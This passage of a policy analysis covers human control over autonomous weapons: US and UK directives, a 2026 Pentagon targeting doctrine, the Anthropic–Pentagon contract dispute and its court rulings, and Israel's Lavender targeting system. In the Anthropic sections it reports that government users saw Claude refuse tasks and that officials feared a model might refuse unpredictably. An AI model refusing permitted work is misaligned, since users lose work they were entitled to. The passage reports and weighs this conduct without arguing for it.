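The 2012 directive seems to have come mainly from the Pentagon's own worries about its weapons. Its stated aim, in the passage FAS quoted, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. Causes of such failures include software errors, cyber attacks and lost communications, any of which could lose a battle or kill friendly troops. The present text's definition of an unintended attack is broad enough to cover hitting a friendly jet or a school bus. Under that text, minimising failures means reducing the risk to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, not "never engaging targets".

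Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted the directive. By his account, the department kept planning for more autonomy in its robots, but nobody had settled how much to allow in weapons. Scharre has some interest in presenting the directive as foresight, but its text supports his account. It requires displays that show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The American officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready status in 2003 lacked that information.

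The timing also makes it unlikely that campaigners caused the directive. Human Rights Watch published its first call for a ban two days before the directive appeared, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following April. Still, Sparrow and Singer had already described the likely outcry, and the drafters could have anticipated it. The directive's 2023 version assigns the Pentagon's head of public affairs to coordinate guidance on how to discuss these weapons, which suggests officials expect the public to care.

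The 2023 revision did more to explain the directive than to tighten it. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) gives the official reasons as advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments appear earlier, ran the office responsible for the directive at the time. He told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. He wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand what the directive meant.

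The revision incorporated the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. These require, for instance, that staff can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision also created a working group to advise on reviews and added a flowchart showing which weapons need review. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the process easier to follow without imposing major new limits. Public unease may have influenced the ethical language, but the flowchart mainly helps weapons developers.

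### The British version

Britain has a similarly flexible standard, which developed more in public. While ministers promised Parliament human control, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent". No existing weapon could do that, so the government could say it had no plans to build fully autonomous weapons while keeping its automated ones.

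Under the ministry's 2022 policy on AI, a person can provide the required "context-appropriate human involvement" by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The policy gives the example of a ship that may need to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked for a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one.

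Years of questions in Parliament led to a public commitment to human involvement. The commitment counts setting limits as involvement, which Article 36 had rejected as insufficient in 2013. Neither government requires a person to approve each strike. The American directive is more useful to an outsider in that it names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must check.

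### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that officers from all the services use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes present systems as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It then envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human "on the loop" instead.

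The chapter goes further and gives two military reasons why US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems": the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI. Speed raises c directly, and an enemy's progress makes a planner less confident that the enemy will keep its own operators. In the earlier example of two rival states, that loss of confidence was enough to make both remove their operators.

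The doctrine does not approve any weapon, and any autonomous drone built to follow it would still fall under Directive 3000.09. It also warns officers against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. These warnings are consistent with the experience of a military that has seen automated systems fail. But the document also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for ethical guidelines, though it does not provide any.

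When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply describes current practice, so it doesn't directly contradict the new chapter, which is about the future. But the official promised more than the directive requires. Whether the official's claims are accurate also depends on what counts as "critical" and as AI, because the Phalanx gun has fired at incoming missiles by itself for decades.

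Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar assurance after Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, saying that both leaders wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government explained how it would check the other's compliance. A person who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in a military decision, so the promise might not restrict much even if both governments kept it.

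The way the doctrine was released weakens outside pressure. The document is unclassified, but the newest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Voters and allies cannot object to a change they don't know about, and in this case their chance of finding out depended on a news agency obtaining the text.

Pressure over civilian deaths is easier to see in the revision, though its effect is uncertain. The new edition of the doctrine says more about reducing harm to civilians. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a process lasting several years, so the strike may have made the work more urgent without prompting it.

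Concern for civilians does not necessarily favour a larger human role either. Several targeting experts hope that more AI would catch mistakes, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging an anomaly for a person to examine. This would add a check to the human decision, but a commander could later cite the software's record as a reason to remove the person.

### The order to rewrite the directive

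On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption.

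The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI to be reliable and controllable. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed", which a human on the loop could do. Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot disable AI that troops depend on, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

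The 90 days ended on 3 September. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says the new directive was still not public at the end of that month. No replacement had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

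Meanwhile, American diplomats in Geneva had helped remove provisions similar to parts of the 2023 directive, including those on reliability, from the UN text. This could mean that the revision will drop those parts too. But Trump's memorandum requires reliable AI, so the diplomats may have objected mainly to an international standard that others could use to judge American weapons.

Analysts disagree about how much the directive's definition should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that directs a force as well as the drones that carry out attacks. A program that chose targets and assigned drones to them without an operator would then count as an autonomous weapon, even if every drone only followed the program's instructions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an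 Overhaul* that the existing definitions need to be updated, not replaced.

The CSIS proposal would bring more systems under review, but its purpose is to help the United States use autonomy faster. CSIS cites an F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026, after which the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members. It wants robots to do the most exposed work while people move back to remote stations and eventually only supervise the robots, stepping in when needed. It also warns that Russia is gaining combat experience with autonomous weapons that the United States cannot get through deliberation.

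This is a serious military argument, but the rescue mainly supports taking people out of aircraft. An operator at a remote station cannot be shot down and can still approve each attack while the link works. Anyone who wants to remove that approval needs a further argument about jamming, speed or the number of drones one person can handle.

### Congress and the defence bill

Legislators have pushed harder than the Pentagon for an explicit human role. In June 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the text on autonomy largely follows a bill by two other Democrats,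 Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and borrows substantially from one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility is less than a decision. Under the "blank check" idea of Champagne and Tonkens, a general could answer for an attack that no person had chosen. The more concrete provisions would do more to preserve control:

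- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it fails.
- The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No autonomous system or AI may make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The requirement for supervision goes further than the directive, which allows some autonomous weapons without it. The requirement's effect would depend largely on how officials applied it to a drone that loses its radio link. They might say the design "allows for" supervision whenever the link works, which would let the drone attack unsupervised when the link fails. Records of target selection would help investigators either way, and so would raise p.

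The draft would also write the senior review into law. Today the Pentagon can weaken the review by revising its own directive, and it may be doing so now. If the review were law, the Pentagon would need Congress's approval to weaken it. This protection comes from outside the military and is probably the strongest in the draft.

The senators' draft largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The draft gives more work to the office that tests weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Republicans could accept these terms without giving up much that the military wanted, which may explain why the committee approved the language.

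The full bill has had a harder time in Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 eight days later. Staff from the two armed services committees then negotiated a compromise. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put firm limits in the final text.

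In early December, Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators might release the final bill within days, and that Congress has passed the act every year for half a century. The Senate's wording on human judgment has no legal force until both chambers pass the compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish.

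Democrats won both chambers in November and take control that same day. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the wording, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so he could try again next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That is better evidence of electoral pressure than the opinion polls, but the question did not single out weapons, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs.

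### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress negotiated, Hegseth announced on 30 September an Autonomous Warfare Command that would be led by a four-star officer. He said that war was changing faster than the process meant to support it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that he wanted large numbers of cheap, precise weapons alongside the expensive ones the forces already own.

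Hegseth assigned a team called Project Agincourt to create the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations. The memo tasks the command with building and sustaining uncrewed forces at low cost. Those aims are military and industrial, and nothing in the announcement suggests a response to public demand.

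A new command for uncrewed weapons does not have to remove people from decisions to kill, because operators can control many of those weapons by radio. But it will create officers whose careers depend on autonomy, which may weaken the professional reluctance that Shachtman described to Singer. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

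The army has also started to reorganise. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes orders of 1 October to establish a new army command and expand the career fields for uncrewed systems and robotics. The army wants to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems by the 2028 financial year, including "autonomous fires", its term for artillery and missile strikes. The orders do not settle whether a person would approve each target.

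Congress has some influence over the new command, though less than over the budget. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but may need legislation for the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

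The commander will still need Senate confirmation. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice by 7 January, four days after Democrats take control of the Senate, so Reed's committee would probably hold the hearing. Senators could ask the nominee there, in public, which attacks a person would have to approve.

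## Refusals by technology workers and companies, from Google to Anthropic

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI from private companies, which gives engineers and executives a chance to set limits that Congress has not. They can refuse to build something, or sell it on condition that the armed forces do not use it for certain purposes. Google refused in 2018 under pressure from its employees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, insisted on conditions in 2026, and the government responded by barring it from defence work.

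### Google and Project Maven

Google began working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding programme, in 2017, but most of its employees learned of this the following spring. More than 3,000 signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking it to promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, but allowed it to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training and other work.

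The protesters objected to helping with killing at all, not to a loss of human control, since Maven left the decision to attack with a person. A company can meet that objection by leaving the project, but leaving does not change how many people approve a strike or how carefully they do it.

Other companies took over the work. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, became Maven's main software supplier, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to about $1.3 billion. Employees elsewhere had less success than Google's. In 2019, Microsoft workers asked the company to cancel a contract for army headsets, but its chief executive replied that it would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions.

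Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That July Google won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, and in December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Employees seemed to have less power over the company by then. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A company can also drop a policy more easily than a state can leave the landmine treaty, because it doesn't need a parliamentary vote or have to give six months' notice.

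### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic accepted military work but set limits on it. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

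In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's narrow limit on weapons still allowed Claude to help find and rank targets if a person decided whether to attack them. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, the programme Google had left, was using Claude to propose targets in the war with Iran. Anthropic was therefore defending the requirement for final human approval, but its terms did little to ensure that the person giving it decided well.

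Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In a public statement on 26 February, he allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, a view few of Google's protesters would have shared. His argument about surveillance was partly moral and legal, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

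Like the argument from competence, the reliability objection no longer applies once the software is good enough. It also overlaps with military necessity, because if Anthropic was right about Claude, a well-informed general would have kept a human operator even without a contract requiring one. The case for a contract is that generals may be poorly informed, as the army was about Patriot after 1991. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing its operations. But Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so the Pentagon had evidence about Claude's performance that the company lacked.

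Besides its argument about reliability, Anthropic maintained that abandoning the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This worry resembles the earlier argument about soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order. Better software would make the worry more serious, because a reliable weapon is more useful to a ruler who wants to replace reluctant soldiers.

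### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. The company had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

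Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the assessment of Anthropic as a risk, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

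### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Congress makes the law, voters choose the president, and the president and his appointees command the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that such decisions must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to remember which program allowed which operation, and a change of ownership at a software company could change what the armed forces could do.

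The other argument is that commanders cannot depend on a tool that may refuse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles has no time for such a call. Some government users had already seen Claude refuse tasks. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A supplier could leave troops without software they were counting on even if it had no wish to sabotage the mission.

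The Pentagon's appeal to the authority of elected government is strongest against a company that interferes after a war has begun. It is weaker against terms that both sides can read before they sign, because a government that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon can also rewrite Directive 3000.09, so a contract for all lawful uses would permit more whenever the directive did. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on human control, which would make the Pentagon's argument much stronger.

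According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its two limits existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them technically. The refusals in the record occurred mainly at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the disputed operation. The Pentagon's worry about dependability is still reasonable, because training might make a model refuse in circumstances that nobody tested. The same worry counts against autonomous weapons, since a model that may not do what officers ask in an unfamiliar situation may also fail to hold fire.

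### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
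| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Lin held that the first law targets covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company had no statutory basis. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

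The appeals court was interpreting a broader law. Katsas reasoned that deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating how it works. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motive did not matter. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless. Henderson concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the free-speech claim.

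The majority's reading is broad, since AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. The failed negotiations explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but they explain less well why Hegseth also forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defence. Lin was reviewing that order as well.

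The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by then. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

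War made the judges more cautious about protecting a company that insisted on human control. In April the same panel had deferred to the government, refusing to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel's comparison of "financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict".

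### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It claimed to have kept similar limits and published some of the contract. The published text allows the Pentagon to use the AI for all lawful purposes, but says the AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

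OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons. This is a practical obstacle to putting them in a drone that has to fight under jamming, but less of one to using them in a command program that assigns targets to many simpler drones. After public criticism, the company and the Pentagon added wording on surveillance of Americans but left the weapons clause unchanged.

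Google reached a similar position by April 2026, when The Information reported that it had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose on classified networks. The reported contract advised against using the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

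Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits, and a group from both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. None of this stopped either company from signing. Consumers briefly rewarded Anthropic, making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. Companies with defence contracts had the opposite incentive. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the bans took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars.

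### When a refusal changes more than the supplier

In the invented example of the jammed drones, removing the operators would gain the army 15 units a month. Suppose no ally or voter objects, but the company with the best software refuses to let it attack without an operator's approval. Another company can supply a substitute in six months, but the substitute's extra mistakes would reduce the gain from 15 units a month to 10. The army loses 90 units while it waits, then removes its operators anyway. The refusal would keep them there permanently only if every substitute were worse by at least 15 units a month, or if every supplier refused.

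Suppliers are unlikely to all refuse. If four companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6 per cent. Reducing each company's chance to 30 per cent, perhaps by punishing the first to refuse, cuts that to less than 1 per cent. Refusing is also easier when rivals refuse, because nobody else takes the contract, and much harder after one of them has accepted. Agreeing in advance to refuse would help, but competing companies that jointly refuse to sell may violate antitrust law.

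Anthropic was harder to replace than Google had been. Other companies had built Claude into their military products, and a new supplier may need a long security review before it can handle classified work. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon could not immediately do without Claude. In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency began using it despite the dispute, according to press reports in the court record. But the government pursued Anthropic's cyber tools while continuing to reject its limits, so being hard to replace gave the company less control over weapons than one might expect.

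No public evidence shows that either refusal kept a human in a decision that the armed forces wanted to make without one. Maven had a human in the loop before and after Google left. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the limit would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time, and the dispute was mostly about who would decide later. The Pentagon still gave up a model it admired to avoid writing that limit into a contract. This suggests that it wanted to remain free to change its mind, though it may also have wanted to warn other suppliers.

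Refusal is more likely to work when only a few companies can make the necessary software and they refuse before the armed forces depend on it. Autonomous weapons mostly do not meet these conditions. A small drone needs to recognise a vehicle and steer towards it, which takes much simpler software than Claude, and many companies can write it. Armies can also adapt open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. A developer who later objects to their use in weapons cannot practically recall them.

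## Human approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza

Anthropic's terms would have let the Pentagon use Claude to propose targets as long as a person decided whether to attack them. The Israeli military says it follows the same rule in Gaza, where its intelligence officers have used software to find buildings and people to bomb since the war with Hamas began in October 2023. One of those officers says he spent about twenty seconds checking each low-ranking suspect. Both accounts say a human was involved, so the dispute is over how much that person decided.

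### From data to an approved strike

Two of Israel's decision-support systems became widely known, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other physical targets, and Lavender, which covers people. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Gospel as drawing on surveillance data, open sources and records of how individuals and large groups move. Gospel reportedly adds an estimate of civilian casualties to each target. An analyst then confirms the target and a commander approves or rejects it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported in mid-December 2023 that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, or over 300 a day. The military said AI had selected many of them.

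The fullest description of Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which the AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024) reproduces. The officers they interviewed said the system worked roughly as follows.

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared.
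2. It looked for those characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.
3. Officers chose a threshold, and people rated above it became potential targets.
4. An officer checked the name.
5. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the person entered the family home.
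6. Officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a limit, chose a bomb and sent aircraft.

The choice of rating threshold may have mattered more than any single approval, because the person who set it was deciding about thousands of people at once. One senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when targets ran short. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

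David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things are going wrong, it is because people have set the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning. An Israeli source quoted in Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) made a similar point, insisting that the army knew how many civilians were likely to die in each home. This is a good reason to blame commanders rather than software, but it doesn't show that anyone judged whether a particular man was a militant.

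### The twenty-second check

+972 and Local Call published their Lavender investigation on 3 April 2024. It relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Four of them said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The number of names rose and fell with the threshold for marking someone, and this was its peak. The figure does not count strikes or deaths.

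The reported error rate came from an internal test about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Officers still checked targets individually if they were senior commanders. Because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, officers checking junior suspects mainly confirmed that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice.

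Only B. gave the figure of twenty seconds, and he was describing his own work. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By his account, the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The voice check could not catch this because the new owner was also male.

The sources had first-hand knowledge and some of them defended the system, which makes them more credible than critics with a single message. But Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the same accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage was not independent confirmation. The accounts also conflict on timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, yet the army reportedly approved reliance on Lavender about two weeks in. The reporter Yuval Abraham says in a later +972 Magazine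 podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that the minimal check continued for many months. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many people it bombed after only a brief check.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces rejected the account when it appeared and published a longer reply in June 2024. In that reply (IDF 2024, last updated 19 October 2026), the military calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". The table compares the two accounts.

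| | Officers in the +972 investigation | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender provides | A rating for each person and a list of suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identifies a junior militant | In effect the software, after a check that the target is male | A trained analyst, with approval from an intelligence officer |
| How officers weigh civilian deaths | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 for each junior target | A separate assessment for each strike |
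| Who approves the strike | Officers working through long lists | An operational commander, who is not the analyst |

The officers describe what they did in practice, which the IDF's account of its required procedures does not cover. An analyst who listens to a voice for twenty seconds and clicks "approve" might meet a requirement for an analyst's approval, but not the rule that analysts must independently examine the basis for a suggestion. The IDF gives no figures for how long checks take or how often analysts reject a name. Those figures would be better evidence of whether analysts follow the rule than another description of the procedure.

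Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also question the twenty-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment*, they cite a later Washington Post investigation and say that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. An intelligence official cited in the NZ Herald's reprint of the Post investigation said that an officer must sign off every recommendation, but this does not show how much thought the officer gives each one.

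The estimate of civilian deaths may also have depended on software. According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and relied heavily on a simple statistical model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. A commander who weighs the likelihood that a target is a militant against the probable number of civilians nearby is making a real decision, but both estimates may have come from a computer.

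### The cost of a fuller check

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. If the army's sample contained 300 names, chance alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold would probably raise the error rate, because people with lower ratings resemble known militants less.

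How many wrong names survive a check depends on what the check can detect. If a list has N names, a share e of them are wrong, and the check catches a share d of the wrong ones, the number that pass is

N × e × (1 − d).

In the next table, only the twenty seconds comes from an officer. The other times, and all the shares caught, are assumptions.

| Check | Time per name | Analyst hours for 37,000 names | Wrong names caught | Wrong names passed |
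|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the target is male | 20 seconds | 206 | 20% | 2,960 |
| Look briefly at the intelligence | 10 minutes | 6,167 | 50% | 1,850 |
| Examine it and confirm who has the phone | 2 hours | 74,000 | 80% | 740 |

A large intelligence service could probably have found enough analysts for the two-hour check if it had thought the work important. The army only had to check people it was about to bomb. At 300 targets a day, that would take 600 hours, or 60 analysts working ten-hour shifts. The real number would be higher, because officers who want to strike as soon as someone comes home have to check more names than they eventually attack. Checking the whole list first would have taken 500 analysts 15 days at ten hours a day, and by then many people would have changed phones or moved.

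B.'s account supports the same conclusion. He said he checked dozens of targets a day. Sixty checks would take 20 minutes at twenty seconds each and five hours at five minutes each. His other duties may have filled the day, but another officer gave a different reason for the short checks. That officer thought junior militants, unlike senior commanders, were not worth an analyst's time, and that the army should therefore accept the errors.

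### Why people approve a machine's mistakes

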